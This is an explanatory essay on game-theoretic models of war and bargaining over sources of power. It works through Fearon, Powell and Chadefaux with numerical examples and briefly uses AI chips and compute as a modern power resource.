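# Bargaining over the sources of power: formal models and limits on AI chips and compute

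## Why might a state that is growing stronger put off a settlement?

Bargaining over the sources of power is negotiation between states about power-generating resources, the assets that will decide who prevails in later disputes, such as strategic territory, a weapons programme or heavy industry. Most formal models of war deal with the narrower problem of bargaining over outcomes, in which states negotiate only over how to divide the things in dispute and take each side's power as given. Much of that work concerns pairs of states whose strength is changing. The rising state is the one both sides expect to gain relative power, and the declining state is the one they expect to lose it.

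Computing hardware for artificial intelligence has recently become another source of state power. AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, which make up most of the arithmetic in a modern AI system. Developers install them by the tens of thousands in data centres, and "compute" usually means the computing capacity, mainly from such chips, used to train and run AI systems. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, by adjusting billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit its training data, or that makes an existing model more capable. The same chips run the finished model, so a state with more of them can train stronger systems and run more copies. Governments expect those systems to matter for weapons design, intelligence, cyber operations and economic growth. Chips are also physical goods that few firms can make, so a government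 can count or withhold them in a way it cannot with ideas. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, citing their military uses.

A state that expects to be much stronger in ten years has a reason not to sign away its claims today, and its rival has a reason to force a decision while it still can. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, makes both reasons precise. The analysis starts with a model in which no state's power changes.

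### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Leaders know before they start a war that both sides will lose lives and resources. Both would do better to agree at the outset on whatever division the war would end in. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) treats why they fight instead as the central puzzle about war, and states it in the form that most later work uses.

Suppose two states, A and B, both want a good of size 1, such as a stretch of territory. A peaceful deal gives A a share x and B the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole good with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Each side also bears a cost, cA or cB, whoever wins. The expected value of war is therefore p − cA for A and 1 − p − cB for B. A prefers any deal that gives it more than p − cA to war, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + cB. The deals between those two points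 form the bargaining range, which has width cA + cB, so as long as war costs anything, some deal exists that both sides prefer to war.

In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 by agreement or pay $20 each to fight over it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off. Costs in the model are relative to the prize, so two states with little to gain from each other have high costs even if a war between them would do little damage.

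The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither government likes gambling for its own sake, and that the good is divisible. Divisibility looks like the weakest assumption, since two princes cannot share a throne. Fearon answered that states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that even if the good cannot be divided, both sides would do better to draw lots at the same odds as the war, because they would avoid the war's destruction. But the loser of the draw could still refuse to accept the outcome.

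Fearon found two explanations for why rational governments fight that he thought would hold up. One is that leaders may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. Just before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could hardly correct the Russian estimate without compromising its plan for winning.

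The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later be able and willing to break it. No court can force states to keep their promises. Powell put more weight on this problem than on private information because fighters in a long civil war usually know each other's strength well after a few years, yet keep fighting. Britain also became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted, which is hard to explain if the war came only from ignorance.

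### A worked example in two periods

Suppose now that the good yields 1 unit in each of two periods, like the annual revenue of an oilfield. The rising state would win a war with probability 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 in the second. If the two sides fight, each takes a one-time loss of 0.1, and the winner of a war in the first period keeps the good for both periods. Both sides value a unit in the second period as much as a unit in the first.

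If nobody fights and each period's division follows the current odds, the rising state receives 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 in the second, a total of 1.0. If it instead signs a permanent settlement at today's odds, it receives 0.3 in each period, a total of 0.6. It therefore does better to wait and to agree to nothing that would bind it later. Impatience reduces the gain from waiting but does not eliminate it. If the rising state values second-period gains at a fraction of their size, the gain from waiting is 0.4 times that fraction.

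Now suppose war is possible again and the rising state makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer in each period. In the second period, the declining state's chance of winning is 0.3, so fighting would be worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to it. The rising state will therefore offer 0.2 and keep 0.8. In the first period, the rising state can offer at most the whole good, so the declining state can get at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 from peace. If it fights in the first period, it has a 0.7 chance of winning 2 units and loses 0.1 by fighting, which is worth 1.3, so it chooses war.

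| What happens | Rising state's total | Declining state's total |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent split at today's odds | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Division follows the odds in each period | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rising state concedes everything now, then uses its new strength | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| War in the first period | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The permanent split looked like a bad bargain for the rising state when it could wait in peace, but it is better for that state than war (0.6 against 0.5). It is also better than war for the declining state (1.4 against 1.3), so both governments would sign it if signing could bind them. But both know that in the second period the rising state can demand 0.8 and the declining state will have to give way. War happens even though both can see a deal inside the bargaining range and neither has misjudged the other.

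At today's odds the declining state can claim 0.7 of the first period's good, so the rising state can add at most 0.3. The declining state will lose 0.4 in the second period because of the coming shift, which is more than the rising state can make up. If the rising state's odds rose only to 0.5, the loss would be 0.2 and the rising state could make up for it. It would offer 0.9 in the first period and 0.4 in the second, for a total of 1.3, which is what war is worth to the declining state.

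### The general condition for preventive war

A preventive war is one that a declining state starts in order to avoid bargaining later from a weaker position. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proved when it must occur in a two-period game like the one above, with the rising state making every offer. Write p1 and p2 for the rising state's odds in the two periods, c for the declining state's cost of war, and d for its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much it values next period's gains against today's. Fighting at once is worth (1 + d)(1 − p1) − c to the declining state. The best peaceful offer is worth 1 + d(1 − p2 − c): the whole good now, then whatever it could get by fighting later. War is the larger of the two when

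p2 > ((1 + d)/d) × p1 + ((1 − d)/d) × c

With d = 1, war requires the rising state's odds to more than double. In the example, 0.7 is above 0.6, so there is war. The result depends on patience. At d = 0.8, the right-hand side is exactly 0.7 and the declining state is indifferent. If it cares any less about the second period, it takes the large concession now and accepts its decline.

When d = 1, the cost of war drops out of the condition as long as a later war would still be worth something to the declining state. A higher cost makes fighting today worse, but it also lets the rising state offer less tomorrow, and the two effects cancel. In the example, the cancelling stops at a cost of 0.3, because the rising state cannot offer less than nothing. Above that cost, the best peaceful total stays at 1 while the value of fighting now keeps falling, and the declining state no longer attacks once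 the cost passes 0.4.

The two-period model makes peace look more likely than it would be over a longer horizon. In this version, a state whose odds are already even can never provoke a preventive war, however fast it grows, because conceding everything in the first period is enough to make up for its rival's loss in the second. In Fearon's version, the odds shift once and stay shifted forever, so one period of concessions has to make up for losses in all the periods that follow. His condition for war is d × p2 − p1 > c(1 − d)². With d = 0.9 and a cost of 0.1, a rise in the odds from 0.5 to 0.7 easily meets it.

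Powell pointed out that this formula has very patient states fighting over very small shifts, because a one-off loss from war becomes trivial against an endless stream of benefits. He instead assumed that war destroys a fraction f of all future benefits. Sufficiently patient states then fight if the shift in the probability of winning is larger than f/(1 − f). If war would destroy a fifth of all future benefits, the shift has to exceed 0.25. If war would destroy half, the shift would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

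The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. In a three-period version of the example, with the same one-off cost of 0.1, war in the first period is worth 2.0 to the declining state. If the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 straight after the first period, the best peaceful offer is worth 1.5 to the declining state. If it passes through 0.5 on the way, the best offer is worth 1.9. War still happens in the second case, but the gap is only 0.1, so a small payment from an outside party would be enough to prevent it.

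The example also depends on who makes the offers. If the declining state could propose the second-period split, it could claim 0.4, since war would then be worth only 0.6 to its rival. Peace could bring it as much as 1.4, so there would be no war. Powell gives a general condition under which the shift leads to war whoever proposes. No peaceful division can last if the amount the rising state could secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure by fighting today. With the numbers used here, the rising state's chance of winning would have to climb from 0.3 to above 0.8.

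### When the rising state waits and when its rival attacks

Peaceful delay and preventive war both come from the same shift in power. The rising state delays because settling at today's odds would mean losing the better terms it expects later. The declining state starts a preventive war because it expects those later terms to be worse for it, and no promise from its rival can rule them out. The rising state does not want this war and would have given up the whole first-period good to avoid it.

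Whether the declining state attacks or the rising state can delay depends largely on how the cost of war compares with the declining state's coming loss. In the example, if war costs 0.1, the declining state attacks, because war gives it 1.3 and a division that follows the odds gives it only 1.0. If the cost is above 0.4, war is worth less than 1.0 to the declining state, so it holds back and the rising state can let the dispute continue. For nuclear-armed rivals, the cost of war is plausibly far above that threshold in most disputes, so delay is probably the more common result of a power shift between them.

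Delay wastes nothing in the example, because the two totals add up to 2 whether or not the states settle. In a real dispute, until the two sides settle, both pay for the forces that back their claims and run some risk of a war that neither intended.

Fearon stressed that a declining state's motive for preventive war is fear of the peace it would have to accept once its rival has grown, rather than fear of a future attack. In his reading of the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraq that held Kuwait's oil, and perhaps later Saudi Arabia's, would not have invaded the United States but would have had a great deal of leverage over it. German and Austrian leaders before 1914 feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but Fearon judged that such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He did not claim that this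 problem caused the First World War by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, and in his view the preventive motive mainly made them more willing to risk war.

### How well the logic holds up

People in a laboratory follow this reasoning only loosely. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had pairs of participants play a two-stage game in which the rising player made both offers and the odds moved in that player's favour between the stages. As the theory predicts, there were fewer wars when the shift was smaller and when the rising player could bind itself to its second-stage offer. But the differences were much less sharp than the theory's prediction of war in one treatment and peace in the other. Letting the players talk beforehand, or meet the same partner repeatedly, also reduced the number of wars. Very high fighting costs almost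 eliminated them if the rising player's first offer was large enough. These were games for small stakes, so it seems unwise to infer more from them than the direction of the effects.

In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, a later survey of this work, Powell questioned how often the mechanism operates in its pure form, because his condition seems to require a very large shift in power, larger than the whole bargaining surplus. Governments that see an adverse shift coming can also offset part of it by spending more on arms, so a big economic shock need not change the odds of victory much.

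A rising state does not always prefer to wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, argue that a powerful state may hold back the economic growth of a weaker one whose rise it fears, and that the weaker state may then prefer war to an inefficient peace, even though it is rising and would probably lose. The two-period example shows a milder version of this. A rising state gains 0.4 by waiting only if its odds reach 0.7. If someone can keep them at 0.3, waiting is worth 0.6, the same as the permanent settlement, and the state no longer has a reason to delay.

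Chadefaux objects to how the standard models are set up. They treat the shift from 0.3 to 0.7 as outside the two states' control, when in practice it often comes from fleets, factories or territory that the rising state could offer to limit or share.

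## What changes when states can bargain over the sources of power?

If a fleet under construction will raise a state's chance of winning a war from 0.3 to 0.7, the state can offer to stop building it. Chadefaux asked why rising states do not make this offer more often. A power shift that leads to a ruinous war hurts the rising state too, so it should be willing to give up some of the capabilities that would make it stronger later.

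Fearon had raised the possibility in a short passage in 1995. He wrote that a rising state may want to transfer away or limit the sources of its new strength, since it may then avoid an attack, provided that states can "reliably" transfer the things that determine military power. He did not prove the claim. Chadefaux proved it in his doctoral dissertation, *Negotiating Power* (2009), and the 2011 article contains a shorter version of the proof.

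### An offer with two parts

The new model keeps the two periods but lets the states bargain over a stock of power-generating resources as well as the good. Both have size 1. The state that makes the offers starts with a share r0 of the resources. Each offer is a pair (x, r), where x is the proposer's share of the good in the current period and r is its share of the resources until the next period begins. If the other state rejects an offer, the two states go to war.

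Resources affect only a state's chance of winning a war. The proposer wins a first-period war with probability p(r0) and a second-period war with probability p(r), where r depends on the resource deal the two states made in the first period. The function p is continuous and never falls as r rises. It equals 0 when the proposer holds none of the resources and 1 when it holds all of them.

Proposition 2 of the article is that every equilibrium of this game is peaceful. An equilibrium here is a pair of plans, one for each state, such that neither state could gain by departing from its plan at any stage. This includes stages that the game never reaches, which rules out empty threats.

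The proof compares war with a freeze, in which the proposer offers to divide the good at today's odds, x = p(r0), and to leave the resources where they are, r = r0. The other state's cost of war is c, and its discount factor is d.

1. In the second period the other state could get 1 − p(r0) − c by fighting, so the proposer leaves it exactly that much.
2. Accepting the freeze is therefore worth (1 + d)(1 − p(r0)) − dc to the other state over both periods.
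3. Fighting at once is worth (1 + d)(1 − p(r0)) − c. Because d is at most 1, this is never more than the freeze is worth, so the other state accepts.
4. The proposer gets its share at today's odds in both periods, plus the c that its rival would lose by fighting in the second. War would give it the same shares minus its own costs.

The proposer can therefore always make an offer that its rival accepts and that leaves the proposer better off than war would, so it never chooses an offer that leads to war. The proof does not show that the proposer offers a freeze, since it may prefer another peaceful deal. The proof also holds for states that dislike gambling, because they prefer a guaranteed division to war even more strongly.

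A freeze is credible even when a promise about future shares is not, because it does not depend on the rising state's restraint. In the second period the rising state still demands as much as its odds of winning allow, but those odds are lower than they would have been without the freeze. A freeze also rules out war under Powell's general condition, because what the rising state could secure by fighting does not grow.

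The article treats B as the rising state in its prose but A as the rising state in its algebra. In the prose, A worries about B's growth, and B gives up capabilities to reassure A. In the algebra, A's odds improve and A makes every offer, while B decides whether to fight. One inequality in the proof also has p(r0) where the argument needs 1 − p(r0). The dissertation has the correct expression.

### The oilfield example with a cap

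In the two-period example, the declining state attacked because war was worth 1.3 to it and the best peaceful offer only 1.2. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war grows from 0.3 to 0.7 because of a resource that it can agree to limit, and let q be its chance of winning in the second period under the agreed cap. War still costs each side 0.1, and both still value the second period as much as the first.

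In the second period the declining state will get 0.9 − q, its payoff from fighting then. To bring its total up to 1.3, the rising state has to give it 0.4 + q of the good in the first period. The rising state can't give more than the whole good, so q can be at most 0.6.

| Rising state's second-period odds | Declining state's share, period 1 | Declining state's share, period 2 | Declining state's total | Rising state's total |
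|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (no cap) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2, so it attacks | 0.5 from the war |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 (equality) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 (freeze) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 (a cut) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Every cap at or below 0.6 gives the same totals, because a tighter cap leaves the declining state stronger in the second period, so it needs less of the good in the first. Even at 0.6, where the rising state's odds double and it overtakes its rival, there is no war, so the cap does not have to keep the two states equal or stop the rising state from growing stronger.

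The concession is even smaller in a numerical example from Chadefaux's dissertation. The rising state's chance of winning a war goes from 1/3 to 0.75, war costs the declining state 0.2, and the declining state's discount factor is 0.9. War is worth about 1.07 to the declining state, more than the 1.045 it would get from having the whole good now plus its later share. Limiting the rising state's later chance of winning to 0.72 would be enough to keep the peace.

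The rising state gets 0.7, which is 0.2 more than it would get from war. Avoiding war saves the combined cost of fighting, also 0.2, and the rising state keeps all of that saving because it makes the offers. If the declining state made them, a freeze would give the rising state only the 0.5 it could get by fighting, and the declining state would get 1.5.

The rising state is indifferent between these caps only because both states weigh the second period equally. If it is less patient than its rival, it prefers a tight cap, which brings it more of the good now. If it is more patient, it will hold out for the loosest cap its rival accepts.

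The limit of 0.6 is high largely because the horizon is short. If the odds shift once and permanently, Fearon's condition applies, and with a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of 0.1, a state that starts at 0.3 can rise only to about 0.33 in one step. It could take another small step in each period after that and reach 0.7 after eight of them, but it would have to hand over all or nearly all of the good during those eight periods, and its total payoff would be the same as under a permanent freeze. With a long horizon, then, a cap that keeps the peace must either nearly freeze the odds or let them shift slowly while the rising state makes large concessions.

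Preventing a war is also easier than removing the rising state's reason to delay a settlement. In Chadefaux's game a rejected offer always means war, so neither state can leave the dispute open. Suppose instead that they can, because war is too destructive for both, and that each period's division follows their odds of winning a war. If the rising state's odds are capped at 0.6, it gets 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 over two periods by waiting, compared with 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 from a permanent settlement at today's odds. It therefore still prefers to wait unless the cap freezes its odds at 0.3.

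A rising state that faces no threat of attack would also lose 0.4 by accepting that freeze, and would want something in return. Spaniel (2015), in *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War*, argues that states can agree on compensation for a suspended weapons programme if preventive war is never an option. Agreement is harder, in his account, when preventive war is not credible today but will be later, because the state considering arming must build while it can or get no concessions afterwards.

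### What the result assumes

Proposition 2 rests on five assumptions about the resource and the states:

- The odds of victory depend on the traded resource and on nothing else.
- The states can divide the resource as finely as they like and move it from one to the other.
- The resource has no value of its own, so a state that gives some up loses only strength.
- There are only two states.
- Each state knows everything about the other, including what it holds and what war would cost it.

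Chadefaux shows that war can become possible again if the resource is also valuable in itself, or if a concession to one rival weakens a state against another. He says less in the article about the assumption that all power comes from the traded resource, though it is probably the most important one for readers interested in rising states.

The total stock of resources in this model is fixed at 1, and the odds change between the first and second periods only if the two states agree to transfer some of it. The freeze in the proof is therefore the status quo. Chadefaux writes that the result holds however large or rapid the power shift is, but his game includes only shifts that the states have agreed to. Applying the result to a state whose power is growing anyway requires a further assumption that the state can give up enough of the traded resource to offset its growth from every other source.

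How much the rising state must give up varies with the case. In the two-period example, it expects its odds to improve by 0.4 and must forgo at least 0.1 of that 0.4. If the traded resource accounts for a quarter of the improvement, forgoing that quarter is enough. If the resource accounts for only 0.05, a freeze leaves the odds at 0.65, and the rising state must also surrender some of what it already has. In the version with a permanent shift and a single step, the rising state would have to forgo more than nine tenths of the improvement.

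Chadefaux considers the objection that a state may scrap its ships while its economy keeps growing. He responds with a second model in which the good being bargained over, such as territory, affects the states' later odds of winning a war. But the states bargain over all of the territory, so this model has no growth outside the bargain either.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) offer some support for treating power shifts as something states choose. In *Known Unknowns*, they argue that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, not from economic growth that nobody controls. If rivals can see such investments perfectly, their model predicts peace, because the threat of a preventive war deters a state from making them. If an investment can go undetected, a state may be tempted to complete it in secret, and rivals who know this may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

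This makes the assumption that each state sees everything much more demanding than it looks in Chadefaux's article, where he makes it to isolate the effect of bargaining over power. In his dissertation, he mentions disarmament that the other side cannot observe as a possible cause of war and leaves it for later work.

The assumption that capabilities are divisible matters less than one might expect. Chadefaux suggests that war could follow if they come in lumps, as with a state's first nuclear weapon, because the rising state might have to concede either too much or too little. This cannot happen in his own game, because a freeze moves no resources and so is available however lumpy they are. Lumpiness is a problem only when growth from elsewhere forces the rising state to make a cut. Even then, cutting too much need not be disastrous. In the example, a rising state that gave up all its strength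 would still end up with 0.7, because its rival would leave it more than half of the good in the first period.

The model also assumes that once the states agree on r, it stays in place until the next round, and neither can take resources back or build more in between. This describes the handover of a province or the scrapping of a battleship fairly well. It fits a cap on future building less well, because the cap is itself a promise, which the rising state could break before the next round of bargaining. Chadefaux notes that even if today's government is sincere, a later one that prizes weapons for their own sake might abandon the agreed schedule of reductions. Bargaining over power therefore solves the commitment problem only to the extent that a breach of the cap is slow, visible or hard to carry out.

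### Capabilities that a state cannot hand over

A state cannot trade away some sources of military strength, such as its army's training, morale and experience or its engineers' knowledge. Chadefaux accepts this and cites Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military strategy, who argues that much of military power comes from strategy and doctrine. If such sources account for enough of the rising state's strength, it may be unable to lower its odds of winning to the level its rival needs.

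His reply is that intangible capabilities mostly work by making material ones more effective. He suggests writing power as a product,

power = M^a × I^(1 − a)

where M stands for material capabilities, I for immaterial ones, and a, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the material part matters. With no material forces, power is zero however high morale may be. A state can therefore bring its power down to any level by cutting M alone. Chadefaux called the problem "largely inconsequential" in the dissertation, and the article makes the milder claim that it is less serious than it might appear.

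The algebra is right, but the size of the cut depends heavily on a. Suppose that a rising state's immaterial capabilities double while its rival's capabilities stay the same. To keep its power unchanged, the rising state has to divide its material capabilities by 2 raised to the power (1 − a)/a. If a is three quarters, it must give up about a fifth of its material forces. If a is one half, it must give up half of them, and if a is one quarter, seven eighths. A government might accept a cut of a fifth, but it is hard to imagine one accepting a cut of seven eighths, particularly if it has other rivals.

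Deep cuts also make the agreement more fragile. In this formula, the gain in power from one extra unit of material is *a* × power / M. A state that cuts M to an eighth to keep its power constant would then gain eight times as much from a small secret addition as before the cut. The know-how that made the cut necessary remains, so the state could recover its strength, and more, by rebuilding.

The reply also depends on treating power as know-how multiplied by material forces. If the two were added instead, so that know-how could partly replace material forces, disarming could not reduce the rising state's power below the level its know-how alone provides. Suppose that know-how alone would give it a 0.65 chance of winning a war in the second period of the example. The declining state needs that chance to be 0.6 or less, so it would attack even if the rising state offered to scrap every weapon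 it had.

The product seems to describe conventional armies better, since well-trained soldiers without weapons or supplies rarely win wars. It is less reassuring for a capability that depends mainly on knowledge and needs little equipment. If *a* = 0.1, a state would have to cut its material capabilities to 1/512 of their previous level to offset a doubling of its know-how, and its rival would have to be able to tell that amount from two or three times as much.

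## What if the resource is also valuable in itself?

In Chadefaux's game, states that can bargain over their power never fight, but the resources that generate power are something like cannon, which help win wars and have no other use. Land also yields food and taxes in peacetime, and the taxes can pay for an army, so a state that gives up a province loses income now and strength later. Its rival gains both and can use the new strength to ask for more.

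In Fearon's (1996) *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, a threatened state usually does better by giving up land a little at a time than by fighting at once, even if it ends up with nothing. War breaks out only in special cases, mainly when the land comes in pieces that are too big or when a tiny transfer causes a sudden jump in the odds of victory. Fearon built the model to check the standard worry about appeasement since Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938, that if every concession strengthens the state that demanded it, perhaps no concession is safe and the threatened state should fight immediately.

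### The demand that a rival will just accept

Two states share a territory of size 1. State 1 holds x and state 2 holds 1 − x, and each state gets a benefit equal to its share in each period. At the start of each period, state 1 announces a new division, as if it had sent troops over the border overnight. State 2 either accepts the new division or goes to war to reverse it. If there is a war, the winner takes the whole territory permanently, the loser disappears, and each side pays a one-time cost c.

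State 1's chance of winning a war is p(x), where x is the share of the land it held in the previous period. A land grab doesn't help state 1 in a war over that same grab, because it has had no time to recruit soldiers or build bases there. If state 2 accepts the grab, state 1's chance of winning in the next period depends on its new, larger share. A period in this model is the time a state needs to turn new land into military strength.

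Write d for the discount factor, which is the same for both states. Holding the whole territory forever is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10 if d = 0.9. Suppose state 1 holds x and demands y. State 2 can then choose between two payoffs:

- Fighting now is worth (1 − p(x))/(1 − d) − c.
- Accepting is worth (1 − y) + d × [(1 − p(y))/(1 − d) − c].

The square bracket is what war would be worth to state 2 in the next period, at the worse odds. State 2 can't end up with less than that, because it could always fight then. It won't get more either, because state 1 makes all the offers and gives away no more than it has to. State 1 therefore raises its demand until the two payoffs are equal. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

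(1 − d) × y + d × p(y) = p(x) + c(1 − d)²

The left-hand side is an average of the share that state 1 demands and the odds of victory this share will give it. The right-hand side is state 1's odds of victory today plus a small premium that exists because war is costly to state 2.

If p is continuous (has no sudden jumps), the left-hand side rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as y goes from 0 to 1. Some demand must then satisfy the equation, unless the right-hand side is above 1, in which case state 1 can take everything. The solution may be smaller than x. State 2 is then strong enough to insist on getting land back, and state 1 hands some over.

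State 1 also prefers making this demand to provoking a war. At worst, war follows one period later, and the delay saves a fraction 1 − d of the two sides' combined costs. State 2 is as well off as if it had fought at once, so state 1 gets the whole saving. With costs of 0.5 each and d = 0.9, the saving is 0.1. The same reasoning applies in every later period, so war never occurs.

### Taking territory in slices

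If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, p(x) = x, the equation reduces to y = x + c(1 − d)². With d = 0.9 and c = 0.5 as before, state 1 takes another 0.005 of the territory in every period. These are salami tactics, a series of demands that are each too small for the other side to fight over.

If the disputed resource had no effect on power and state 1's odds stayed at 0.5, state 1 would take c(1 − d) = 0.05 at the start and never ask for more. Because the resource does affect future power, state 2 resists harder and state 1's opening demand is only a tenth as large. But state 1 has taken the same 0.05 in total after ten periods, and it keeps demanding more.

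The two outcomes are worth the same to state 2 at the outset. If it gives up 0.05 once, it has 0.45 in every period, for a discounted total of 4.5. If it loses the land slice by slice, it starts with 0.495 and ends with nothing, but the discounted total is also 4.5, the same as its value for an immediate war. In the model, survival matters only because of the land the state holds. A government that cares about its country's survival for its own sake might see a large difference between the two outcomes.

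In Fearon's formula, the slices continue at 0.005 until state 2 is gone, but they would probably end sooner. Once state 1 holds 0.95, a war is worth nothing to state 2, since 5% of 10 only just covers the cost of fighting. State 1 can then take the rest at once. Starting from an even split, that happens in the ninety-first period.

A more patient state 2 gives up less each time. At d = 0.99, the slice is only 0.00005. This is partly because a one-time cost of war matters little to a patient state, but Fearon notes that the slices also shrink towards zero, though more slowly, if war does permanent damage.

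*Salami Tactics* (2021) lists five conditions that make small, repeated land grabs attractive to an expanding state: retaliation would be costly, reversal is unlikely, the grabs are easy to carry out, the state can calm fears that it will come back for more, and there is more to take. Its two cases are the American annexation of Florida and, two centuries later, Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine.

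Most of the five conditions have a counterpart in the model, but the one about calming fears does not. State 2 foresees every later slice and still gives way, because no single slice is worth a war. Real governments don't know how far a rival intends to go, so reassurance probably matters more to them than in the model. The size of the demand matters both in the model and in real disputes. In February 2022 Russia tried to take far more of Ukraine at once than before, and Ukraine fought.

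### Offence dominance and defence dominance

How the bargaining ends depends mainly on how much the odds of winning respond to resources when the two sides are nearly equal. Fearon speaks of offence dominance if a small shift in resources near equality changes the odds a lot, and of defence dominance if it changes them only a little. Other writers use these terms for the advantage of striking first or for how easy it is to attack and seize ground. Fearon's measure includes neither, though he sketches how to add an advantage for the attacker or defender.

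The simplest way to vary this is to make the odds a straight line through the middle, p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx, kept between 0 and 1. The slope b is 1 in the example above. A state with 60% of the land wins 55% of the time if the slope is 0.5 and 70% of the time if it is 2. The table shows state 1's final share for three starting points, with d = 0.9 and c = 0.5 as before.

| Slope of the odds | State 1's first demand from an even split | Final share if it starts with 0.3 | Final share if it starts with 0.5 | Final share if it starts with 0.8 |
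|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (defence dominance) | 0.509 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (offence dominance) | 0.503 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

With a slope of 0.5, state 1's share settles at 0.6 wherever it starts, and the distance to 0.6 shrinks by one eleventh in each period. If state 1 starts with 0.8, it has to give land back. State 2 then holds a fifth of the territory but would win a war 35% of the time, so fighting is worth 3 to it and keeping its fifth forever is worth 2. Each piece of land state 2 recovers raises its chance of winning by less than it raises its income, so it has less reason to fight as its share grows.

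With a slope of 2, a division that gives state 1 0.45 of the land could also last, but it is unstable. If state 1 starts with 0.46, it takes slightly more in each period, and state 2 has nothing left in fewer than 70 periods. If state 1 starts with 0.44, it has to keep giving up land to avoid war, and after about 60 periods it holds only 0.05. It keeps that much because 0.05 of the land forever is worth 0.5, exactly what state 2 would lose in a war to seize it.

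State 1 absorbs its rival faster when offence is dominant, even though each side knows how much it would later lose by making a small concession. Starting from an even split, this takes 35 periods when the slope is 2, compared with 91 when the slope is 1. The first demand is smallest when the slope is 2, at less than 0.003, but each slice state 1 takes makes the next one bigger.

To check that these results don't depend on state 1 making all the offers, Fearon considered any bargaining procedure that lets either side fight in any period, as long as the land keeps moving in one direction. He calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight than live with the present division forever, and he shows that a dissatisfied state never loses land peacefully. With a slope of 0.5, state 1 is dissatisfied if its share is below 0.4, and state 2 is dissatisfied if state 1's share is above 0.6. State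 1's share therefore ends up between 0.4 and 0.6, and who makes the offers affects only where in that range it settles.

With a slope of 2, the larger state is dissatisfied. Once state 1 holds more than 0.55 or less than 0.45, the larger state absorbs nearly all of the smaller one, regardless of which state makes the offers. With a slope of 1, neither state is ever dissatisfied. The slow absorption described above then happens only because state 1 makes all the offers, and a different bargaining procedure could leave the border unchanged.

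Fearon inferred from his model that large states should be more likely to absorb small ones when weapons favour the offence, and that secession should be more likely when weapons favour the defence. If nuclear weapons favour the defence, as many scholars have argued, existing states and federations would face more pressure to break up than to merge. He acknowledged that this was a loose application of a model with only two states.

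### Land that comes in pieces, and sudden jumps in the odds

Two changes to the model bring war back. (A government that likes gambling for its own sake would do so too, but Fearon found that neither interesting nor plausible.)

The land may be divisible only into pieces of a certain size, because of geography or because a government gains nothing from holding part of a region. Suppose the slope is 2 and state 1 holds 0.6 of the territory, so its chance of winning a war is 0.7. State 1 would rather fight than accept this division, and state 2 would give up at most about 0.008 of the territory to avoid a war. If the smallest piece that can change hands is 0.01, state 2 would rather fight than give it up, so no transfer can prevent war.

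Cutting the land into finer pieces doesn't solve this. However small the pieces are, state 2 refuses to give up even one if the states are patient enough, because it cares more about the lasting loss of strength than about one more period of peace. At d = 0.99, for example, it would fight over a piece of 0.001.

If neither state is dissatisfied, the same refusal keeps the border where it is. At an even split with a slope of 2, state 2 would again fight over 0.01, but state 1 prefers keeping its half to war. Rough equality is therefore stable, and so is an extreme imbalance, where the dissatisfied state has too little left to gain from a war. The risk of war lies between these cases. Historians and diplomats have long argued about whether imbalances of power cause wars, and critics of the idea have asked why the weaker side would not simply make concessions. In Fearon's model it may refuse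 because conceding would leave it open to extortion.

A jump in p can also cause war, even if the land is perfectly divisible. Suppose each state holds half the land and a river marks the border. State 1 would win a war with probability 0.6, and any foothold on the far bank would raise that to 0.8. With d = 0.9 and war costs of 0.5, war is worth an average of 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 per period to state 1. Staying behind the river is worth only 0.5, so state 1 won't accept the present border.

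State 2 compares fighting now with conceding a sliver of land, again per period:

- Fighting gives it 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35.
- Conceding gives it half the land for one period and then the value of a war at the worse odds, which is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.185.

State 2 chooses war, even though both states would have preferred a permanent border anywhere between 0.55 and 0.65. Once state 1 is across the river, war is worth 0.75 per period to it, so it has no reason to stop at 0.65, and state 2 knows this. State 2 would also fight over a much smaller foothold, as long as it raised state 1's chance of winning above about 0.617.

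Powell argues that this is the same mechanism as in the standard case of preventive war, except that the odds shift because of a concession rather than outside growth. The river example meets his general condition because the amount that state 1 could secure by fighting, discounted and added up over all periods, grows by 1.25, which is more than the bargaining surplus of 1.

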